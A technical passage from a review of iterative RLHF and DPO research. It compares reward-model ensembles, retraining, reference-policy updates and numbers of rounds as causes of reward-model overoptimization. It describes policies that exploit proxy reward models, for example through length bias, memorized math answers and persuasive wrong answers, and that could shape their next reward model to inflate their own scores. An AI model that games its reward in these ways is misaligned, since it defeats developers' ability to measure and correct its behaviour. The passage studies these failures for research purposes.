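The last formula subtracts a penalty when the models' scores differ. Suppose four of the models give a bad answer 2 points and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give a good answer 1 point. The bad answer has the higher mean, 1.4. But its lowest score is −1, and its penalized score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.68, so the good answer ranks higher under both conservative formulas.

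Best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers caused no overoptimization with the two conservative formulas, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. All three formulas achieved higher gold scores than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the conservative formulas delayed the decline in gold score but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles still helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy.

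Wolf and colleagues found that combining reward models from successive rounds helped less than pooling the data from those rounds. When each reward model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their parameters worked no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters each, the results from taking the mean or lowest score improved considerably and came close to those from pooled data by round four.

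Part of the difference may be that the reward models in Wolf and colleagues' ensemble were trained on answers from different policies. If the policy discovers an exploit in round three, only the fourth reward model has been trained on labelled examples of it, so three outdated scores can outweigh the accurate one in an average. Using the lowest score allows the newest model to block the exploit, but it also allows an outdated model to block a good answer of a kind missing from its training data.

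No formula for combining reward models' scores can remove an error that all the models share. The five single-round reward models had the same training data and the same pretrained base. If longer answers were usually preferred in that data, all five would probably overrate length, and their agreement would make the scores look more reliable than they were.

### Where the next policy starts

The starting policy made the largest difference between success and failure. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the SFT model with continuing from the latest policy, and with a compromise that blends parameters:

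$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k} = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

Here $\theta_{k-1}$ are the parameters at the end of the previous round and $\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}$ are those at its beginning. Setting $\eta$ to one gives the latest policy, and smaller values keep the new start closer to the old one. Under both the blend and continuation, the KL penalty was measured from the new start, so nothing pulled the policy back towards the SFT model.

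When policies were carried over from one round to the next, they overoptimized in rounds one and two, and their mean gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Matching runs that restarted from the SFT model improved in every round. Their reward models were trained on the same kind of equal sample, so the reward model's data can't account for the failure.

Blended starts fell between these extremes. Their average gold score rose steadily but did not catch up with restarting, and the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover. Blending worked better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that with more rounds blending might equal or overtake restarting, which discards useful learning along with the exploits.

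A better reward model could repair the damage if training were exact, but real training learns only from sampled answers. In the earlier example with three answers, B is good and C is an exploit. After 12 exact rounds with a beta of 1 and a frozen reward model, the policy answers C almost every time and B only about once in 8,000. With a perfect reward model, between four and five more exact rounds would bring B back to half of all answers. But 256 samples from the policy after round 12 would contain no B 97% of the time. The new reward model can give C a low score, but the policy rarely produces a better answer for it to reward.

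This matches Wolf and colleagues' explanation that long optimization had lowered the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. It also shows why restarting from the SFT model works so well, since that model still produces a range of answers and the policy trained from it has no old exploits to unlearn.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inheriting the previous policy's parameters, because the continuing policy was also optimized for longer. By the end of round four, it had trained for 24,000 PPO steps, compared with 6,000 for a policy restarted each round.

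### How a policy shapes its next reward model

Retraining also lets the policy indirectly influence its future reward, because different answers from the policy lead to a different reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) works out what ordinary training omits by treating the reward model as fixed.

They treat the process as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first, and the reward model responds by fitting the judgments of the policy's answers. If the policy's objective includes this response, it is equivalent to ordinary training with a modified reward:

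$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in which changing the reward model's parameters would most increase the policy's average reward. The influence function $I(x,y)$ is a vector describing how those parameters would shift if answer $y$ counted slightly more in the reward model's training. Their inner product, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, therefore estimates how much producing this answer now would raise or lower the policy's reward after retraining.

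The term is easier to understand in a simplified form. Suppose the reward model learns by minimizing its squared error against the true quality $U$, and we count only an answer's effect on its own future score. The term then becomes, up to a constant,

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. An overrated answer gets a penalty because its score will fall once the reward model trains on it, while an underrated one gets a bonus. The gradient factor makes the adjustment larger for answers whose scores respond strongly to training. PPO omits the term and pursues whatever scores well today. Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" for the case where this repeatedly leads the policy into the reward model's blind spots and away from what people want.

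Accurate labels on an overrated answer should lower its score, so the paper's claim that feedback on such answers reinforces the reward model's errors need not be true. Its appendix offers a more plausible account, in which the reward model corrects each error only after the policy has exploited it. The policy would then move on to another error, and retraining would never catch up.

Unlike the simplified term, the full term rewards any answer that would raise the policy's average future score, whether or not the policy's other answers deserve higher scores. A policy trained with it could therefore learn to produce data that inflates the next reward model's scores.

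### Accurate scores for a poor answer

One of Gauthier and colleagues' examples is simple enough to solve. An answer is a list of numbers $y$, and the reward model scores it as $w \cdot y$, where $w$ is a list of weights. A cost of $\frac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ replaces the KL penalty, so the policy's best answer is $y = w/\beta$. True quality $U(y)$ has a single peak at some target answer. After each round, the reward model takes one training step on the policy's answer:

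$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,w + \eta\,\big(U(y) - w \cdot y\big)\,y$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Since $y$ is a multiple of $w$, so is $w_{\text{new}}$. Retraining can change the length of the weight vector but not its direction, because the policy only gives answers along that direction.

The process settles where $w \cdot y$ almost equals $U(y)$. The reward model then scores the policy's answer accurately, but the answer is past the best point in its direction, and that direction usually misses the target. With Gauthier and colleagues' simulation settings and a typical starting reward model, the formula gives a final quality of about 3.9 out of 10, compared with 6.0 at the best point in that direction.

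Wolf and colleagues call a reward model "performatively stable" if it would come out unchanged after a developer optimized a policy against it and then retrained it on that policy's answers. They suggest that such a model would not be overoptimized, but PPO breaks a condition of the theorem that would guarantee reaching one. In the linear example, the reward model is stable and accurate on the policy's answers, yet the policy is still far from the best answer. To judge whether retraining has succeeded, a developer therefore has to check that the gold score is high, as well as that the gap between it and the proxy reward is closing. The gold score did rise from round to round in Wolf and colleagues' best configuration.

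This policy gives a single answer each time, but real policies are less restricted. Varied samples would give the reward model data in other directions, which is another reason to preserve variety between rounds.

### A correction and its tests

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the missing term to the policy's objective, a method they call foresighted policy optimization (FPO). The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, and the simplified one requires the true quality, which a developer doesn't know. Their practical version estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If training has just lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated, so the method uses the change

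$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) - r_{\text{old}}(x,y)$$

as the correction. A similar formula covers reward models that learn from pairs.

One experiment tested the simplified term, using the true quality, on a small neural reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each answer consisted of ten numbers, and the reward model trained on the 50 most recent answers. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinarily trained policy moved towards the target and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it.

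Two simpler changes also helped. Widening the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse without any correction. Keeping every past answer, instead of the latest 50, let ordinary training approach the target, though increasing the number kept from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. These results are consistent with Wolf and colleagues' experiment, in which pooled data and larger reward models were also beneficial. They also suggest that omitting the steering term need not cause alignment collapse.

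The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the best. A frozen copy of the original Llama model then wrote its own answer and compared the two in place of a human rater, and the reward model trained on that comparison. After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

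| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Practical FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against practical FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The advantage behind the 63.2% result could come from extra information rather than from taking future retraining into account. That version consulted the simulated rater when choosing among the eight answers, while ordinary training had only the reward model's scores. Its policy also declined to answer some questions, including one about vaccines and DNA that the ordinary policy answered correctly. Declining may have helped it, because the judge's instructions penalized confident falsehoods.

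Practical FPO is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. Gauthier and colleagues report $p = 0.029$ for a one-sided test, or about 0.057 two-sided. They trained each policy only once, so the test doesn't account for variation between training runs. The estimate seems sound, since it had the right sign for about 93% of candidate answers.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary retraining caused a collapse in a language model. Gauthier and colleagues compared the trained policies with each other but not with the original model. The simulated rater scored answers by how probable the original Llama model found them, which has little to do with truthfulness. Retraining also changed only the reward model's final layer, which left it little capacity to correct its mistakes.

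### What new labels can and cannot repair

Retraining works best when the reward model misjudges answers that the policy already gives often. Those answers appear in the new comparisons, so the reward model can learn to score them properly if the labels are accurate, it has enough capacity to represent the difference, and it trains on enough old data to keep what it learned before. A rare exploit may appear in too few comparisons to affect the next reward model, then become common during the following round of optimization.

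New labels also can't correct mistakes the raters make. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the same gold model supplied the labels and the final scores, so every new comparison was right by definition. If persuasive wrong answers fool human raters, as in Wen and colleagues' study, the new comparisons will teach the next reward model to prefer those answers, however often the developer retrains it.

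Even when retraining removes an unwanted feature, it may reduce other gains. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that retraining over five rounds curbed a bias but sacrificed some of the gains in win rate.

### How far results from small models carry

Wolf and colleagues' main reward model had about a sixth as many parameters as the policy and a hundredth as many as the gold model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize, so a developer with a larger one might see less damage in round one and benefit less from retraining. The policy's size may matter too. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the largest policy passed its peak much earlier than smaller ones trained with the same judge. Increasing the size of both models could therefore make the problem better or worse.

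The distances were also unusually large. Wolf and colleagues' ways of combining reward models differed most clearly beyond 50 nats, and the first-round collapse came at around 200, while Stiennon and colleagues' final summarization policy had moved only 14 nats from its supervised model. Within the first 50 nats, all the ways of combining reward models performed about equally well, so the choice between them may hardly matter to a developer who stops early.

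The results are even harder to apply to iterative DPO, which usually continues from the latest policy and also makes it the new reference. This resembles the option that failed in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but a round of DPO may change the policy much less than 6,000 lightly penalized PPO steps. The loss of variety is the result most likely to apply, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers to the same prompt. If the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, there is little difference to learn from, even with a perfect reward model.

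## How much is due to the number of rounds, and how much to the strength of each round?

A single round of DPO can ruin a policy if beta is small enough, so strength alone can cause a decline. No comparison so far shows that dividing the same amount of optimization into more rounds makes exploitation worse. Continuing from the latest policy matters largely because it lets small steps add up, which we would expect whether the decline comes from the number of rounds or from their strength. Strong early rounds may also reduce the variety of the policy's responses, leaving less to learn from in later rounds.

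### A test at equal distance

A developer could separate the two explanations by training several policies for one, two, four or eight rounds, using the same starting policy, frozen reward model, prompts and training method. The developer would adjust beta or the number of steps so that every final policy had the same KL divergence from the starting policy, then compare gold scores. If errors compound, policies trained for more rounds should have lower gold scores.

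Exact training would give every run the same policy, so any difference in gold score would come from inexact training. Saving checkpoints throughout each run would make the test more informative, since two runs can have the same gold score at one distance and different scores at another.

The test requires the KL divergence from the starting policy, which can differ from the sum of the divergences between successive rounds. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. If four rounds each move the policy by 0.1 nats, it ends about 1.6 nats from the start when they all move it in the same direction, but only about 0.4 nats when their directions are unrelated. Giving every round the same KL budget would therefore let runs with more rounds move much further from the starting policy.

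None of the five studies compared below varies the number of rounds while holding the total KL divergence fixed. Rashidinejad and Tian got similar benchmark scores from one round and three rounds on the same prompts, but they did not match the total KL divergence across the two conditions.

### Continuing from the latest policy or starting again

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* compares the two starting points directly. The researchers used DPO to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct traits such as "lucky", a superstitious optimism, and "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone. The first cycle had 100 pairs, in which the winner was an example of the trait and the loser was the initial model's answer. In later cycles, the latest model's answer automatically won over the initial model's, without a judge, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version.

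GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait in answers to 12 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than its score in the model from the first cycle.

When each cycle continued from the latest model, the lucky trait grew in every run with 80, 120 or 160 pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the scores for luck and misanthropy stayed close to their original levels. The only restarted configuration that amplified a trait used 600 pairs per cycle and a constant learning rate, and the trait's score stopped rising after the second cycle.

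This is a large difference, but the continuing models also received more training. After five cycles, a continuing model has learned from five sets of pairs, while a restarted one has learned from only the last set. The reference model differed too, because each cycle used its starting model as the reference. The study measured traits but not KL divergence, so it can't show whether the two kinds of model would behave differently at the same divergence.

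The DPO formula helps to explain the result. If winners come from a policy $p$ and losers from a policy $q$, the exact solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the latest policy differs from the initial one by a tilt of $a$ towards the trait. With a beta of 0.1, an exact cycle that continues from the latest policy increases the tilt to $11a$. An exact cycle that restarts from the initial policy still increases it to $10a$, because the winning answers carry the trait. The restarted models showed almost no growth, so the real cycles must have been far weaker than exact ones.

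If each cycle adds only half the tilt already present in the winning answers, then after four cycles the continuing policy has 5.1 times its original tilt, while the restarted one has 6% of it. Each cycle adds the same fraction in both cases, but restarting discards what the earlier cycles added. The configuration with 600 pairs fits this explanation, because one of its cycles had as many pairs as five cycles of 120.

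The strength of each cycle also affected coherence in the runs where the trait grew. Coherence dropped sharply in three of these runs, which combined large datasets with weak penalties. One used 120 pairs and a beta of 0.025, and two used 160 pairs and a beta of 0.025 or 0.05. In the other runs, the answers stayed mostly coherent and became more varied.

Without DPO, a model repeatedly trained to imitate its own documents showed no significant trait amplification, even though each round continued from the latest model's weights. The researchers also repeated some imitation runs in which a "hopelessness" trait had grown, using the same first model but different random seeds afterward. The trait grew again in 16 of 30 repeats that continued from the latest model and in 20 of 30 that restarted. Imitation trains the model toward a fixed target, while DPO keeps pushing it away from the losing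 answers.

These results don't transfer directly to training with a reward model. The experiment was designed so that the preferred answers changed whenever the policy did. A frozen reward model doesn't score an answer higher for being new, so it creates similar pressure only when it keeps giving higher scores for more of some feature, as a model with a strong length bias might.

### Does a moving reference do more than add optimization?

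Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, compared fixed and moving references on math problems. Their policy, based on Gemma-1.1-it-7B, could run Python code while solving them. They adapted DPO to leave the interpreter's messages out of the loss, since the policy doesn't write them.

The researchers trained the policy for three rounds, each on a different third of 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, they collected 20 answers from the latest policy and 10 from the previous one, then paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. Checking the final result is more reliable than scoring answers with a reward model, but a policy can still exploit it. This policy sometimes gave a memorized result after faulty reasoning, and the researchers filtered out some of these cases.

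The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder problems, after all three rounds. The third column gives the total tilt that exact training would reach if a correct answer earned one point and an incorrect one earned none.

| Reference | Beta | Total tilt | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 0 | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 10 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Moving | 0.5 | 6 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
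| Moving | 0.1 | 30 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Moving | 0.01 | 300 | 81.7 | 50.1 |

At a beta of 0.1, moving the reference model improved accuracy by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a moving reference effectively removes the KL penalty, which helps here because the reward is accurate and correct solutions are a small fraction of possible answers. If so, the gain comes only from more optimization, and a fixed reference with a smaller beta should do equally well. They tested the fixed reference only at 0.1, so the table lacks the most useful control, a fixed reference with a beta of about 0.033.

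The total tilt doesn't fit this explanation well. The moving reference with a beta of 0.5 has a smaller total tilt than the fixed one (6 versus 10), yet it scored 2.9 points higher on GSM8K and 1.7 points higher on MATH. Each gap is a little less than twice its standard error, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The penalty also can't have been what limited the fixed-reference policy, at least on the training problems. If the original policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a total tilt of 10 would raise that to 99.6%. In the run with a moving reference, the share of correct training answers rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, so even that policy was far from its exact solution.

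A more likely advantage is that moving the reference restores the training signal on pairs that the policy already separates by a wide margin. The policy may then move further in the same number of steps, so the gain could still come from more optimization. This would show up in the two policies' KL divergences, but not in beta.

Both versions use the SFT model as the reference in round one, after which the policy scored 81.5 on GSM8K and 49.1 on MATH. With the fixed reference, both scores were lower after three rounds. If the fixed reference merely slowed training, accuracy should have stayed level or risen. Each drop is only about one standard error, though, so it may be due to chance.

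With beta at 0.01, the policy improved most in the first round, but its gains shrank in the next two and it finished behind the policy trained at 0.1. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid loss of diversity in the answers the policy learned from. The final gaps of 2.2 and 1.1 points are small enough to leave some doubt that the smaller beta did worse.

The study's other experiments also suggest that variety matters. When all 30 answers came from the latest policy, MATH accuracy did not improve in the third round, and the final score was 49.5 instead of 51.2. Sampling only six answers per prompt gave a score of 49.2, while 12 did as well as 30. If a policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all six answers will be correct in 74% of cases, which leaves no incorrect answer to pair with them. With 30 answers, this happens only 21% of the time.

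Training mostly made the policy more likely to produce solutions the SFT model could already produce. When a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the trained policies and the SFT model did about equally well with more than 16 attempts. A strong early round can therefore limit later rounds without teaching the policy to exploit anything.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also found that updating the reference model helped on math problems. With a fixed reference, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short answers, and accuracy fell when it did. Shorter answers were more often correct at the start of training, so training on the preferred answers made the policy briefer, until its answers were too short to solve the problems. Faster training also increased the risk of collapse. Because the reward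 fell along with the length, this was a training failure rather than reward-model exploitation.

These math results don't show that a moving reference is safe with a flawed reward model. The extra movement that leads to more correct solutions could also lead to more exploits. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that moving the reference gave a higher true reward than lowering beta, which is some evidence against assuming that a moving reference makes exploitation worse.

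### A few large rounds or constant updating

Exploitation might be worse in fully online training because the policy can respond to the reward model's mistakes at every step. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that a few large rounds are much less likely to cause reward hacking. Its experiments show exploitation in online training but don't test whether fewer rounds would reduce it.

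The NVIDIA researchers treated the scores of a 340-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. They used it to label answers to 120,000 prompts, trained a smaller reward model on those labels, and optimized Llama 3 policies online against the smaller model. Their method resembles DPO, but it trains the policy until its implicit rewards for two answers differ by as much as the reward model's scores do. This avoids the effect of hard labels, which record only which answer is better and so push the difference to keep growing.

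The smaller reward model's scores still kept rising while the true scores fell. Even the best checkpoints, which the researchers chose using the true scores, had gained little:

| Policy | True score, 8B | Win rate over SFT, 8B | True score, 70B | Win rate over SFT, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.28 | 50% | 5.47 | 50% |
| Offline DPO on the true judge's labels | 5.50 | 70.5% | 5.81 | 81.7% |
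| Online, learned reward model | 5.36 | 57.3% | 5.50 | 52.9% |
| Online, true judge | 5.66 | 78.6% | 5.92 | 85.7% |

The comparison between offline DPO and online training changes the source of feedback as well as the training method. The offline policy learned from the true judge's labels, while the online policy learned from a reward model that imperfectly copies that judge. A fair test of a few large rounds would train iterative DPO against the same learned reward model. Sun and colleagues used the true judge for both training and evaluation in their iterative experiments, so those runs had no proxy reward to exploit.

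Scores rose in every iterative run. For the 70-billion-parameter policies, the win rate over the SFT model rose from 75.9% to 85.2% to 90.3% over three large offline rounds, and from 85.7% to 88.3% to 90.1% over three online rounds. The offline policy started lower but had caught up by the third round. Later rounds also used new prompts, so part of the improvement may come from the additional data.

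Sun and colleagues also argue that updating the reference differs from lowering beta, because the developer can control the quality of each new reference. The two are equivalent in the exact algebra, but choosing a checkpoint between rounds also stops a round before quality falls and prevents the next round from inheriting a bad policy. This protection requires a trustworthy score for choosing the checkpoint. A developer who chooses by the proxy reward may select the policy that exploits it most.

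Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied the updating schedule more directly. A separate copy of the policy wrote the answers, and they refreshed this copy every $s$ training steps. Setting $s$ to 1 gives online DPO, and never refreshing the copy gives offline DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 chat prompts for up to 1,500 steps against a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a beta of 0.01 and a fixed reference model.

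| Refresh interval | Refreshes in 1,500 steps | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never | 0 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 10 steps | 150 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | 300 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every step | 1,500 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

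The column headings give the benchmark and its judge, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. Refreshing helped greatly, but doing it ten times as often made no consistent difference, except on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where more frequent refreshing did better. On math problems, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step, with 58.9% and 58.7% accuracy on MATH500, a subset of MATH.

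If each update passed on errors that the next one amplified, 1,500 updates should do more damage than 150. The results don't show this. The experiment held the learning rate, beta, reference and maximum number of steps constant, so it comes closest of these studies to the test at equal distance. But Lanchantin and colleagues did not report KL divergence, and the policies may have moved by different amounts.

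The table compares the best checkpoint from each run, which the researchers chose by the reward model's score, adjusted for length. They made this adjustment because answers generally grew longer in the online and semi-online runs as the policy exploited the reward model's length bias. A run that declined badly after its peak could still appear near the top of the table. The results are therefore better evidence of the quality each schedule can reach than of what happens if training continues.

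On the chat task, the largest rounds, with a refresh every 100 steps, made training too unstable to use. With 32 prompts per step, the policy would have gone through the same 1,000 prompts about three times between refreshes. The math runs worked with this interval, but they used a larger beta, a moving reference and far more prompts.

### How much damage one round can do

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the effect of strength without repeated rounds. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 pairs that GPT-4 had scored, using a fixed reference and up to three passes through the data, and varied only beta. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

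| Beta | Mistral model | Tulu 2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate |

Both models improved as the penalty weakened, then got worse. The Tulu model collapsed completely at a beta of 0.005. If training were exact, one round at that beta would be equivalent to four rounds at 0.02 with the reference updated after each round. The Tulu model collapsed without any errors passing from round to round, so a collapse after those four rounds would not have to come from such errors.

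The equivalence is only approximate in real training. The effect of a given beta also depends on the model. A beta of 0.01 was the best setting for the Mistral model but too small for the Tulu one. In Raychev and colleagues' short online runs, even 0.002 was not too small.

To find the source of the instability, Liu and colleagues examined the probabilities of individual tokens. With a smaller beta, more tokens became much more or much less probable than under the reference model, which they think makes degeneration more likely. A common check, how accurately the implicit reward ranks new pairs, did not reveal the problem. For the Mistral model, this accuracy was highest (76.6%) at a beta of 0.005, even though the win rate had fallen.

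The learning rate can have a similarly abrupt effect. In Xiong and colleagues' preliminary math experiments, a rate of $10^{-6}$ destroyed the policy's reasoning after a few steps, while training succeeded for three rounds at $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Developers who compare recipes by their number of rounds can easily miss this difference.

But another round can have effects that more training on the same answers does not. In the length-control experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, answers grew much longer with new samples, but extra passes through the old ones brought no significant gains. The single-round experiments show that a decline can happen without repeated rounds, but they don't rule out an additional effect from sampling again.

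### Can a later stage undo an earlier one?

If inherited errors are hard to remove, a policy that learns something harmful in one stage should still show it after the next. Results from Lanchantin and colleagues, who trained policies on chat prompts and math problems in different orders, partly test this. The chat stage used the frozen reward model, and the math stage checked answers automatically. GPT-4o judged the responses on Arena-Hard.

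| Training | MATH500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Math only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat, then math | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Math, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Chat training reduced math accuracy by 12.4 points. Subsequent math training repaired that loss and brought accuracy within 4 points of the policy trained only on math. When math training came first, chat training erased the whole gain in math accuracy. The most recent stage largely determined how well the policy did at math, so the damage from earlier chat training was not permanent.

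The benefits of chat training lasted better. A policy trained on chat and then on math scored 62.3 on Arena-Hard, higher than after chat training alone. The increase may be because Arena-Hard includes math and coding questions.

By contrast, Wolf and colleagues' carried-over policies had lost much of their variety and failed to recover. The chat-trained policy here still solved over a third of the MATH500 problems, so the math stage had correct answers to reward. Recovery may therefore depend more on whether the policy can still produce good answers than on how many rounds came before. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different training methods, and worse math performance does not necessarily mean that the policy exploited the chat reward model.

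### Do errors pass through the reference policy?

Fu and Xue's main evidence that mistakes pass through the reference policy is that using a weighted blend of earlier policies as the reference prevented the third-round decline. The blend reduces the influence of early errors, but it also reduces the total amount of optimization.

For example, suppose the blend averages the log-probabilities of the original policy and every later one with equal weight. Ordinary exact rounds have total tilts of $1/\beta$, $2/\beta$ and $3/\beta$. With the blend, the tilts are

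$$\frac{1}{\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \frac{0+1}{2}\Big) = \frac{1.5}{\beta}, \qquad \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \frac{0+1+1.5}{3}\Big) \approx \frac{1.83}{\beta}$$

The third-round policy is therefore 39% less tilted towards the reward than in ordinary iterative DPO. An error that occurred only in round one would enter the third policy at half its usual size, but its share of the total tilt would fall only from 33% to 27%. In this example, most of the reduction in early errors comes from weakening training overall.

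Fu and Xue's own weights may give a different balance, but the problem of interpretation is the same. The blended reference could have helped by keeping the policy from passing the peak of the gold score. Ordinary iterative DPO with a larger beta, about 1.6 times as large in the example above, would be a useful control. If it did as well as the blend, we would not need to suppose that the reference passes on errors.

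Other evidence suggests that exploitation can happen without this mechanism. The steep fall under Raychev and colleagues' Thinking judge and the growth in answer length in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment both happened with a frozen reference. In the math experiments, updating the reference improved the results. Liu and colleagues also cite Gorbatovski and colleagues (2024), who found that updating the reference improved DPO. None of this rules out Fu and Xue's mechanism, which may still operate when a reward model is consistently wrong and each round starts from the previous one.

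### How the comparisons line up

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed | Explanation it favours | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued or restarted cycles, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* | Beta, pairs per cycle, source of losing answers | Starting policy, reference, total training | Carry-over, though total training could explain it too | Weak |
| Continued or restarted policies, Wolf and colleagues | Rounds, kind of reward-model data | Starting policy, total PPO steps | Carry-over, through lost variety | Moderate |
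| Fixed or moving reference on math, Xiong and colleagues | Beta, number of rounds | Reference, probably distance moved | Neither; moving the reference helped | Moderate, but only for a reliable reward |
| Beta over three rounds on math, Xiong and colleagues | Number of rounds, moving reference | Strength of each round | Both, since strong early rounds limited later gains | Weak |
| Online or iterative training, Sun and colleagues | Base models | Judge and schedule together | Neither | None on this question |
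| Refresh interval on chat, Lanchantin and colleagues | Reward model, beta, reference, maximum steps | Number of refreshes | Total amount | Weak to moderate, since it compares peaks |
| One round or three, Rashidinejad and Tian | Prompts | Number of rounds, possibly other settings | Total amount | Weak |
| Beta in a single round, Liu and colleagues | Data, reference, one round | Strength | Total amount | Strong that strength is sufficient; none on whether rounds add harm |
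| Ordinary or blended reference, Fu and Xue | Number of rounds | Reference, total tilt | Either | Weak |
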